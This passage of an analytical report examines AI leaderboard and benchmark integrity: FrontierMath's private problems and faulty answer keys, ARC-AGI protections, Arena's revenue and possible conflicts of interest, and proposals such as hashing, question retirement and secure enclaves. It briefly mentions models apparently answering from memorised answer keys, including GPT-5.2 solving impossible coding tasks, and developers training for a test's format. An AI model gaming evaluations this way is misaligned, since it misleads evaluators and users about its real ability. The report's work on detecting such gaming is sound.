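In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December and that the benchmark had changed since. Epoch adds that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better software around the model, or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than Epoch's 290. Any of these could explain the gap without misconduct, but the public could not check which did because it could not run the test.

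### Did the access help OpenAI?

Epoch has since gone further than its first offer by withholding both the questions and solutions of 20 of the harder "Tier 4" problems from OpenAI. In the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private questions and 237 of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports these figures and compares GPT-5.4 Pro's performance on the two groups.

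| | Problems OpenAI has in full | Problems Epoch holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 (solutions only) |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 (questions and solutions) |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the scores in the left-hand column should be higher. They are higher in the first row and much lower in the second, but Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, shows no advantage either. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were held out.

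These results are evidence against heavy memorisation, but they can't rule out a small amount. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about ±15 points. A five-point boost from memorisation would be too small to detect, but it could easily decide which model ranks first.

The current FrontierMath page still gives OpenAI exclusive access to "a subset" of the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish what it finds, but under the terms it disclosed, it can't share OpenAI's problems with anyone else without written permission. A rival that doubts its own score therefore can't inspect the questions behind it. (Whether money from ranked companies influences operators is a wider question.)

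### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026, Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and one with a misworded question, and adjusted the scores. It also found a mistake in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but their answer didn't match the one Epoch intended.

The bigger discovery came in May, when a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that Epoch's ongoing AI-assisted review of the whole set had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the final count in June was 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350.

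If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. The scores published before June probably understated what the models could do, perhaps by a lot. The effect on the ranking is less clear, but the errors would tend to narrow the gaps between the leaders' scores, since models can't earn credit for right answers on faulty problems.

But anyone who had seen the answer key could earn that credit. A model that repeatedly gave the old, wrong official answers would very probably have seen them, much as GPT-5.2's success on impossible coding tasks suggested it was working from memory. Epoch could check for this in the logs it keeps of its runs.

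| Test | Are the questions public? | Who counted the faults | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | OpenAI, which made the selection | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | Yes | OpenAI, a ranked developer | 27–34% |
| FrontierMath, version 1 | 12 of 350 | Epoch AI, the operator | 42% |

The table shows that expert authors and reviewers let many faults through whether or not the questions are public. It doesn't prove that secret tests have more faults, because the auditors used different standards. Outsiders found none of the large batch of errors in FrontierMath, since they could see only 12 problems.

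Epoch deserves credit for publishing the count even though it made its own past scores look bad. A less open operator could have fixed the problems quietly or left them alone.

AI-assisted review makes such audits much cheaper, and OpenAI says flaws are easier to find now than they were a short time ago. But unless the operator of a secret test runs the reviewing model on its own machines, it sends the questions, and probably the answers, to an AI company.

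### How Scale AI and the ARC Prize Foundation guard their questions

Scale AI normally exposes each set of private questions on its SEAL leaderboards to a developer only once, because it assumes the developer may keep them. The ARC Prize Foundation instead tests many models from the same developer on the same semi-private puzzles, under no-retention agreements, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

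| | Scale AI (SEAL) | ARC Prize Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Main defence | One exposure per developer, with exceptions | No-retention agreements, yearly renewal |
| Check for leaks | Not found | Compares public and semi-private scores |
| Check on the questions | By Scale AI itself | Human test-takers; academics review the method |

SEAL's rule is stricter about leakage, but it makes it awkward to compare a developer's new model with its last one. Wohnig and colleagues rate SEAL's private data as resistant to contamination but its quality control as opaque, since only Scale AI checks the questions. OpenAI's findings on SWE-Bench Pro, another Scale AI product, partly support that criticism.

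The foundation tests its puzzles on people and publishes the human results for the two newest versions. This is a useful check on a secret answer key, because people should keep failing a puzzle whose official solution is wrong.

To detect leaks, the foundation watches the gap between scores on public puzzles, which models may have memorised, and scores on semi-private ones. If the gap narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. But the gap can also narrow without a leak, because both sets have become easy. A model that scores 60% on the public set and 50% on the semi-private set has a 10-point gap, while one that scores 97% and 95% has a 2-point gap.

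The foundation applies a similar test before it accepts an outside team's result. On ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within 3 points. Each puzzle in the 120-task semi-private set is worth 0.8 points, so a result fails if the scores differ by four puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3 the allowance is 15 points, so a fairly large leak would go undetected.

Some of the foundation's rules are less convincing. It tests commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with so many customers can't risk tuning its models to a puzzle. Meta earned far more than that when it tuned a version of Llama 4 for Arena's voters. The policy also caps a semi-private run at $10,000, yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, lists a semi-private result that cost $26,000. The policy doesn't mention exceptions.

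### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI complained in July 2026 that the foundation's test set-up had held its model back on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ordinary settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of losing them. With both switched on, the model finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

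The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% overall officially and 38.3% in OpenAI's set-up, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two GPT figures probably aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI says the score tripled and 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted that general settings available to every customer are fair, as long as testers report them and their cost. The foundation now separately reports results from its standard set-up and from developers' own set-ups.

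OpenAI could make this case because the foundation publishes its testing software and some of its games. It didn't need the secret ones.

Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, and it was the first of these models built after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the secret ones. Training for the format would produce a large lead on ARC-AGI-3 but not on similar tests. On Witness, another developer's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Witness may measure somewhat different skills, however, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

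### The model in *The Benchmark Ceiling*

Esposito and Zhang base their case for closed questions and open procedures on a formal model. In it, a published score is an AI model's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise:

score = q + ξ + ε/B

B is the test's validity, or how well it separates the leading models. When B falls, the noise term grows and the score becomes less informative. A question adds more to B the closer its difficulty is to what the best models can do. Exposure reduces that contribution, so a question with an exposure of 0.5 counts for half as much as an unseen one.

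Validity changes from one period to the next:

B(next) = (1 − δ) × B + A

Here δ is the share of validity that the test loses, and A is the validity that the operator adds by renewing the test. Publishing questions increases their exposure, which raises δ and lowers validity. Validity rises when the operator publishes its procedures, because this makes it more accountable and so increases A. Independence from the ranked companies also increases A.

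Suppose a test has a validity of 100, loses 10% of it each period and gains 10 points from renewal, so it stays at 100. If publishing the questions raises the loss to 30%, validity drops to 80 after one period.

Esposito and Zhang assume that exposure speeds up the loss and that accountability helps renewal, and their conclusion about opposite effects follows directly from those assumptions. They have no data on the size of either effect. Their evidence, on the pay of expert question writers, supports the separate claim that hard questions are expensive to replace.

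The model also leaves out the main benefit of open questions, which is that outsiders can find and repair faults. A wrong answer key would belong in the bias term ξ, but the model does not link ξ to openness. If these repairs added 25 points of validity in the example, the published test would end the period at 105, ahead of the secret one. The FrontierMath case makes a benefit of that size plausible.

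Publishing procedures isn't always safe either. Esposito and Zhang count optimising for a test's format as a form of exposure, but in their equations only publishing questions increases exposure. If Anthropic did train on puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-3, a description of the test was enough to help it.

People can catch some faults in a test from its public procedures, such as the rule for selecting questions, without seeing the questions themselves. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general-knowledge test, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed, which unfairly lowers those five models' scores. For example, if models A and B are equally good and each solves half of all tasks, a test built only from tasks that A solves and B fails would give A 100% and B zero.

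SWE-Bench Pro could be used to estimate the numbers missing from the model, since its public and private tasks were built by the same method. Scale AI could have independent engineers audit the private tasks, as OpenAI audited the public ones, then track scores on both. The difference in scores would give a rough measure of contamination from publishing the tasks, and the audit would show how many faults had gone unnoticed because the other tasks were private.

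## Do payments from ranked companies affect rankings?

No study has shown that a payment changed a model's rank on a leaderboard, but nobody seems to have run a study that could detect this. Some of the developers at the top of Arena's tables are also its customers, and Arena doesn't publish a full list of who pays, how much they pay, or when they started. Money could affect a ranking without anyone faking a score. On Arena, the most direct way would be for a rich developer to buy more private tests than its rivals can afford.

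### Arena's customers and investors

Before it had anything to sell, Arena wrote that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". It began selling such services in September 2025. According to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, a customer gets a contract with delivery dates, a detailed analysis of its model based on votes from Arena's visitors, and samples of those votes. Sacra, an investment-research firm, adds that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts.

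The business grew very quickly:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $0.6 billion | None from evaluations |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million (December 2025) |
| June 2026 | None | | Over $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

LMArena (2026) announced the January figures in a press release. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, reported the June revenue in *$100M in eight months*. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the October figures and lists Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors.

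Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it can be much higher than what a company has earned. Arena's $30 million rate in December is about $2.5 million a month. Felicis, an investor, wrote that Arena would exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. Arena can't have earned that much from a product three and a half months old, so Felicis was probably quoting an annual rate too. The rate can also fall quickly. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports Angelopoulos as saying that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue is not recurring.

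LMArena's press release named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs the company works with, and The Information lists Microsoft as a customer too. Sacra infers from the speed of growth that a few large customers provided most of the early revenue. If five developers accounted for 80% of the $100 million, they would pay Arena an average of $16 million a year each, enough for Arena to worry about losing one.

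Neither list includes Anthropic, yet Polymarket's monthly bets on which company would top Arena's table were settled in Anthropic's favor from February to September 2026, according to DeFi Rate. This suggests that developers don't have to pay to lead, but the evidence is weak because both lists give only examples and Anthropic may also be a customer.

Money also flows from Arena to the developers. Sacra notes that Arena pays many of them for access to their models.

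### How other operators earn their money

Ranked companies also pay Design Arena, a smaller voting leaderboard that competes with Arena. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the leaderboard's annualised revenue reached $60 million in July 2026, mainly from leading AI labs. The labs buy private evaluations, preference data and launch-day benchmarking.

Scale AI has the closest tie to a ranked developer. It sells training data to AI companies, and in June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in it. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale therefore ranks its part-owner's models against those of Meta's competitors. Three months after the deal, it launched SEAL Showdown, its voting leaderboard. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a Scale product manager as saying that the voters are unpaid and take part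 for free access to expensive models. Outsiders could look for favouritism by checking whether, since the deal, Meta's models have ranked higher on SEAL than on similar tests elsewhere.

Less is public about the other companies. Artificial Analysis's published methodology covers its tests and weights but not its income. Vals AI has venture investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in Arena. Epoch AI is a non-profit that names its large donors, though OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath problems.

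### Buying more private tests

Arena lets a developer test as many unreleased variants as its capacity allows. Sacra describes this testing as part of the paid service. If Arena charges for every vote, a developer with a bigger budget can test more variants, and each extra variant is another chance at a lucky score. If all the variants were equally good and each received 1,000 votes, a developer that could afford 27 would score about 16 points higher through luck alone than one that could afford two, even though Arena applied the same rules to both.

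LMArena promised "flexible pricing" for open-weight models and non-profits, which could narrow that gap. It didn't publish its prices or say whether any private tests remain free.

Contracts with delivery dates could also give paying customers' tests priority. In September 2025, LMArena counted more than 2 million votes a month, or about 67,000 a day. Suppose customers order tests of 20 variants, each with 3,000 votes, within three days. Those tests would use 20,000 votes a day, about 30% of the total. Models without a contract would collect votes more slowly and have wide confidence intervals for longer.

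Arena's cap on hidden models limits this by leaving at least 60% of the places to public models, but many of those belong to the same customers.

The big developers already had an advantage before Arena began charging. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models. The inequalities that Singh and colleagues found also predate the charges, so payment can't have caused them, but it could widen them. To check whether it does, outsiders would need a list of private tests showing when each developer requested the test, when it began, how many votes it received and whether the developer paid. Arena must already have most of this in its billing records, and it could publish the list without naming the variants.

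### Choosing what to rank

An operator can help a developer by creating a leaderboard for something the developer's models do well. Arena's paid evaluations cover software engineering, law, medicine and scientific research. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that Arena is also expanding its public leaderboards into law and medicine. Those leaderboards should help users in these fields and also advertise Arena's paid evaluations.

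No public evidence shows that a customer asked for a category or paid for one. But even a well-justified change can favour a customer. Arena's adjustment for factual accuracy, for example, helped OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. Correcting for false answers is sensible whichever company benefits, but an outsider can't tell whether Arena would have made the adjustment if it had helped Anthropic's models more. Arena could remove the doubt by announcing each new category and its rules before it has any results.

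### Selling the data back

LMArena gives customers samples of votes for "auditability". SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that customers can use these samples to verify their scores. A paying developer can therefore check its own result in a way that the public, which gets an unstated fraction of the data, can't.

The samples could also help a developer train its next model to please Arena's voters. The Next Web quotes Angelopoulos saying that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback for improving models. This suggests that developers pay Arena to help train their models as well as to measure them.

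Of the ways money might affect a ranking, access to Arena conversations has the best evidence, although that evidence is about the effect of the data, not of payment. Singh and colleagues found that training on these conversations greatly improved a small model's results on Arena-style prompts, as scored by an AI judge. To learn whether paying customers benefit, outsiders would need a test with human voters and figures for how much data each developer receives.

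### Holding back embarrassing results

An operator may hesitate to publish results that could embarrass a large customer, but Arena's record on this is fairly good. In March 2026 it published BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge nonsensical questions or play along. It covered more than 80 models from all the major developers, and the share of questions that a model clearly challenged ranged from 2% to 91%. In October Arena launched its Alignment Index, which reports misconduct by agents.

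Outsiders can't see any studies that Arena decided not to publish, and Arena's policy is to keep the scores of abandoned variants private. An operator could address the problem of unpublished studies by announcing each study before running it, as medical researchers do with drug trials. Arena also funds outside academic research on evaluation. This may produce useful work, but some of the people best placed to criticise Arena may come to depend on its money.

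### Why the ranks alone can't settle it

Comparing the ranks of customers and non-customers would prove little. A company that can afford large evaluation contracts can usually afford to train a good model, so customers would rank higher even if Arena were fair.

A better study would compare the same developers' Arena ranks with their ranks on other leaderboards, before and after they became customers. That requires the contract start dates, which are private. Because there are only a handful of large customers, the study would also miss small effects, even though an advantage of 5 rating points is enough to swap first and second place in a close month.

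### Reputation as a restraint

Operators answer that a ranking nobody trusts is worth nothing to its owner. According to TBPN Digest, Arena would destroy its own value by selling the top place, even for a nine-figure sum. A $100 million bribe would equal only about 3% of Arena's $3.1 billion valuation, and discovery could cost the company most of that value.

Customers also have a reason to want honest results. A flattering score doesn't help a developer choose between two versions of its own model, and may lead it to release the worse one. Sacra considers neutrality part of the business model for this reason, but it also lists the tension between ranking developers and charging them as a risk to the company.

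This is a convincing argument against selling ranks outright. It is less convincing about small advantages such as faster tests, extra variants and more data. Customers can value these without wanting a false score, and the public would struggle to detect them. Reputation also restrains an operator only if its readers can go elsewhere. Design Arena and SEAL Showdown collect votes as Arena does, so The Next Web overstated the case when it reported in June 2026 that Arena had no direct competitor left after Yupp, another start-up that ranked models by votes, closed in March. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy suggesting another alternative, the rankings of OpenRouter, a service through which companies switch between models. Those rankings reflect which models customers use.

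### Eight researchers who distrust rankings

If people use rankings they don't trust, losing their trust hurts the operator less than the defence assumes. For *The Trust Paradox* (May 2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers for 30 to 45 minutes each. They report that all eight doubted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One described a leaderboard as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting point for choosing which models to try.

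Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their choices. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. All eight preferred voting leaderboards to fixed tests, partly because the prompts come from real users. Only one raised conflicts of interest among operators, while seven asked for leaderboards to show cost.

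Eight interviews can reveal a pattern but are too few to measure how common it is. Even if the eight had been a random sample of researchers, complete agreement among them would be consistent with a true share as low as 63%. The interviewer, a master's student who used leaderboards, instead recruited them through one university's computer science department and personal contacts, and was the only person to code the transcripts. None was interviewed as a corporate buyer, whose decisions matter most to Arena's customers. Sadeghi and colleagues call for larger surveys and for studies of what people actually do after seeing a ranking.

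The interviews therefore weaken the reputation defence only a little. They also suggest that a biased ranking may harm researchers less than critics fear, since most of those interviewed asked a colleague first.

### Bets on the top model

People also bet on Arena's rankings. On Kalshi and Polymarket, they buy contracts that pay out if a prediction comes true. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* describes monthly markets on both sites for which company has the top model on Arena. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, put trading across AI prediction markets at about $20 million in August 2025. By November 24, 2026, that month's markets on the top model had drawn about $1.95 million across the two sites, according to DeFi Rate.

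Small details of Arena's method decide who gets paid in bets on its rankings. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* reproduces rules that settle the bet on the ranking with style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces the rules of a 2025 market that used the ranking without style control. Both markets break exact ties alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI. On Kalshi, a tie normally counts as a loss, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*.

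The two sites can also produce different outcomes for the same month. In October 2026, Polymarket's contract on Google won, while none of the three models listed on Kalshi did. DeFi Rate attributes this to Kalshi's contracts naming particular models rather than covering everything a company might release. People who bet on what looked like the same question got different results, even though Arena hadn't made a mistake.

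These bets give outsiders a reason to care about a few rating points on a particular day. A model launched in the last week of a month is judged on its early score, when any luck from private testing has its largest effect. Arena's staff and the developers can see unreleased results that traders would pay to know. Bettors could also try to vote down a rival model, and a few votes can decide a close race, although voters can't choose which models appear and Arena filters suspicious voting. On 22 November, Google had the top two models, so swapping them would not have affected bets on the company, but it could have decided a Kalshi contract on either model.

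## Can results be verified without publishing the tests?

Results can mostly be verified without publishing the tests, as long as the operator gives up some questions or some control. The operator can prove that it didn't change a secret test, give outsiders a good chance of catching false scores, and largely prevent developers from seeing the questions. It can't show that the questions are good unless someone qualified reads them. Five methods address different complaints, and some have only been proposed.

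| Method | Complaint it answers | What it leaves unproved | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a fingerprint of the test | The operator changed the questions | That the questions are good, or that no developer has seen them | Part of the PeerBench prototype |
| Retire questions and publish them | Nobody can check the answer key | That the questions still in use are sound | Part of the PeerBench prototype |
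| Let a third party hold the test | The operator checks its own work | That the third party is competent and independent | NIST started a small programme in 2026 |
| Run the test in trusted hardware | The developer kept the questions | That the questions are good, or that the hardware and its host are honest | Trials in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Register every submission | The developer hid its bad scores | That the developer didn't run other tests elsewhere | Proposed in the TRUST framework |

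### Fingerprinting the questions

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. An operator can therefore publish the fingerprint when it finishes a test and release the questions a year later. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

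The operator attaches a long random number to each question before fingerprinting it, so that an outsider who guesses a question can't confirm the guess by fingerprinting it. The operator can also combine all the fingerprints into one, usually with a Merkle tree. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on transport data, describes this method. With 500 questions, someone checking one of them needs at most nine other fingerprints and learns nothing about the other questions.

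A matching fingerprint doesn't show that a test is good. A fingerprint of FrontierMath wouldn't have revealed its faulty problems or OpenAI's access to the solutions. An operator could also fingerprint ten tests and later publicise whichever gave the results it liked, unless it had to name the official one in advance.

Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a developer prove that a model earned a certain score on the fingerprinted test without showing anyone the model or the questions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests using one fingerprint to compare two models on the same hidden test, but concedes that a score on a hidden test is "information-free in a vacuum", so readers would need further proofs about what the test contains. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also describes the method as orders of magnitude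 slower than the trusted hardware it uses instead.

### Retiring questions in public

PeerBench is a design by Wohnig and colleagues for a leaderboard that publishes its questions after use. Contributors write private tests and register a fingerprint of each test and its scoring code. Every registered model answers each test once. When PeerBench retires a test, it publishes the questions, replies, marks and reviews, and never uses the test for a new score.

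Under this system, a wrong answer key can't stay hidden forever, but it can distort scores until the test is retired. Buyers may have acted on those scores by then.

Deciding when to test each model is harder. Wohnig and colleagues think the fairest method is to test all models at once on unseen questions and then discard the questions, but this uses up questions very quickly and makes it hard to compare models from different rounds. They want to offer both immediate scoring and joint rounds at the end of fixed periods of one day, two days, four days and so on. The prototype prioritizes immediate scoring, so a developer's second model may get questions that the first model has already answered on the developer's servers. PeerBench treats the second model's score as preliminary until all of those questions have been retired.

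The prototype is online, but the paper reports no trial of it, so nobody can yet say how many good tests volunteers would write or how often reviewers would catch bad ones.

### An example with 500 questions

Fingerprints, retirement and registration work better together. A leaderboard with 500 questions could combine them like this:

1. On 1 January, the operator publishes a separate fingerprint for each question and its answer, plus one for the scoring code.
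2. Developers register the models they want tested, and the operator immediately adds each one to a public list.
3. The operator tests all the models in the same week. It publishes the scores and a fingerprint of every reply and mark.
4. On 31 March, a public lottery draw picks 100 questions. The operator publishes them with their answers, random numbers, replies and marks.
5. Outsiders recalculate the fingerprints, mark the replies again and report faulty questions. The operator corrects the scores.
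6. The operator adds 100 new questions and publishes their fingerprints. The other 400 keep their old ones, so anyone can see that they haven't changed.

To give a favoured model 5 extra points, the operator would have to falsify 25 of the model's 500 marks, and the draw would miss all 25 only about 0.3% of the time. One extra point would take five false marks, and the draw would pick at least one of them 67% of the time. A single wrong mark might be an honest mistake, but several in the same developer's favour would be hard to explain. The check works only if the operator finalises the marks before it knows which questions will be drawn.

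A dishonest operator could invent the model's replies as well as its marks. To check for this, outsiders could ask the public version of the model the 100 published questions and see whether it does about as well as the operator reported.

The published questions also help estimate how many of the hidden ones are faulty. If outsiders find faults in 20 of the 100 published questions, then about 20% of the 400 hidden ones are probably faulty too, give or take 9 percentage points. That would be a good reason to review all 400 before the next round.

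Under random retirement, each question has a one-in-five chance of retiring each quarter, so about a third of the original questions would still be in use after five quarters. A developer that had stored them could train on them for more than a year. Retiring the oldest questions first would remove them all by then, but the operator would know which marks outsiders were about to see and could falsify the others for a while.

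Outsiders can look for this kind of training by comparing scores on old and new questions. If a model scores 80% on the 400 old questions and 65% on the 100 new ones, while its rivals score equally well on both, its developer probably trained it on the old ones.

The protocol needs 400 new questions a year. Retiring the whole test every quarter would be safer but would take 2,000 a year, which few operators of very hard tests could produce.

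### Letting a third party hold the test

*TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, addresses how outsiders can audit the quality of a test they aren't allowed to see. One approach is for a trusted third party to keep the questions and check a random sample. If it checks 60 of 500 questions and finds no faults, the share of faulty questions is very probably below 5%. For a test like FrontierMath, though, the third party would need specialists who could spend hours on each problem.

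NIST, the US government's standards agency, has begun to hold secret test data itself. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* started in July 2026 and uses data kept in a closed environment to test models that researchers volunteer. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is far from ranking chatbots.

PeerBench would spread the job among many reviewers. At least three look at each test, seeing small random portions as images they can't copy, and rate it from −1 to 2. The rating then helps set the test's weight in the ranking:

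weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (author's reputation / 100)

The reputation term is capped at 2 and the weight can't fall below zero. This formula, which Wohnig and colleagues say is open to change, favors established authors. A test that reviewers rate 0 still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200. A test that reviewers rate 1.5 gets 1.05 if its author has no reputation.

Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings match the consensus. This discourages careless reviewing, but it also penalises a reviewer who spots a fault that everyone else missed.

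A third party can't stop a developer from seeing the questions if the model runs only on the developer's servers.

### Running the test in trusted hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chipmaker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator both check this signature before they send anything. Then the developer uploads its encrypted model, the evaluator uploads its encrypted questions, and the enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down.

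*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of biology questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the files and compute the result.

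Schnabl and colleagues built a fuller prototype in 2025 and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), so they had to compress the model. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Compression probably explains most of the gap, because the compressed model did about as badly outside the enclave. The enclave run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but its price table gives that ratio for an ordinary processor with no enclave.

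Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% when the software was set up properly and 30–40% when it wasn't. They ran models of up to several hundred billion parameters on a single machine. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

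The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI evaluation non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed, supplied by the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own private prompts. Google couldn't see the prompts in either test, and the model's weights stayed hidden from the evaluators.

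*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), explains the set-up but doesn't give Gemini's scores or the cost of the run. It acknowledges weak points. Some of Google's code was too difficult to convert into a form the evaluators could inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

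According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, the company from which the evaluators were hiding their prompts, so this protection is less reassuring than it would be with a neutral provider. An operator could reduce the risk by choosing another host, as OpenMined did in 2024 when it used Microsoft's cloud.

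The software around an enclave can also fail. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint of its software. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run other code, and users would still have seen a valid fingerprint.

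Even a perfect enclave would not notice a wrong answer key.

Enclaves could also help with the complaint that the ranked model isn't the one people use. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave links the score to a fingerprint of the model and publishes both in a public log. If the developer also serves customers from an enclave, each customer can check that they are using the model that received the score. But the developer would have to run its whole service this way. Trask, Messing and colleagues have also yet to extend their method to the clusters of machines that the largest models need.

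Trask, Messing and colleagues say that, for now, legal agreements and code review delay these tests more than computing does. Such delays may be acceptable for a government safety test, but a leaderboard that adds several models a week would need a standard contract and code that the evaluators had already approved.

### Registering every submission

If developers had to register a model publicly before testing it, they could still withhold a bad score but could no longer hide the test. If Arena had kept such a register in early 2025, readers would have seen that Meta tested 27 variants and published one score.

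*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a leaderboard that no single company would run. The sponsor of a test publishes a fingerprint of its questions. Each developer registers a fingerprint of its model, pays a deposit, and can't change the model afterwards. Several independent computers then run the model on the questions, and auditors who don't know its name mark the replies. The scores go onto a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can edit unnoticed.

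Huang, Tan and colleagues present this as a design and report no leaderboard results. Their measurements, such as 72.4% accuracy at checking models' reasoning, come from other parts of the framework. They estimate that human review costs $0.50 to $2.00 per segment of text, so having one reviewer read 500 short replies would cost $250 to $1,000 per model.

The independent computers would have to run the model, but the description of the leaderboard doesn't explain how they could run a closed model without its weights or its developer's servers. The framework's guarantees also depend on fewer than a third of the auditors being dishonest, and ranked companies could afford to bribe a lot of auditors.

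The rule on withdrawals is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can invalidate a bad score by withdrawing the model. The registration stays on the record, so readers would see that a score was missing but not how bad it was.

A developer could also bypass any register by testing its variants privately and registering only the best one. This is easier on a fixed benchmark with public questions than on Arena, where the developer would have to recruit its own voters. Arena could get most of a register's benefit without a blockchain by listing each private variant under its anonymous label when testing begins and adding the developer's name when the test ends.

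## Who could oversee the evaluators?

Governments and non-profits are building ways to check AI developers and the auditors who inspect them, but none of the laws and schemes described below lets anyone order a leaderboard operator to correct a ranking. The only ones that apply to leaderboards are voluntary reporting standards, which mostly show readers what an operator has left out. An operator that misreports risks damage to its reputation and, less probably, a legal claim.

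### What a false claim costs today

Leaderboard operators can punish developers by removing their models or by criticising the developers in public, as Arena did with Meta over Llama 4. Others can publicly criticise an operator too, but nobody can remove it, because it runs the leaderboard.

A company buying an AI service can write a benchmark score into the contract and claim compensation if the model falls short. Arena's paying customers also have contracts, so they could complain about a faulty evaluation. People who read the ranking for free generally have no contract to rely on.

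Advertising law covers more people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have evidence for a measurable claim before it publishes one, and competitors can sue over false advertising. Regulators have already acted on accuracy claims by AI companies:

- IntelliVision said in its marketing that its face-recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC objected in 2024 that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested.
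- Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC cited independent testing that put it at 53% on general text.
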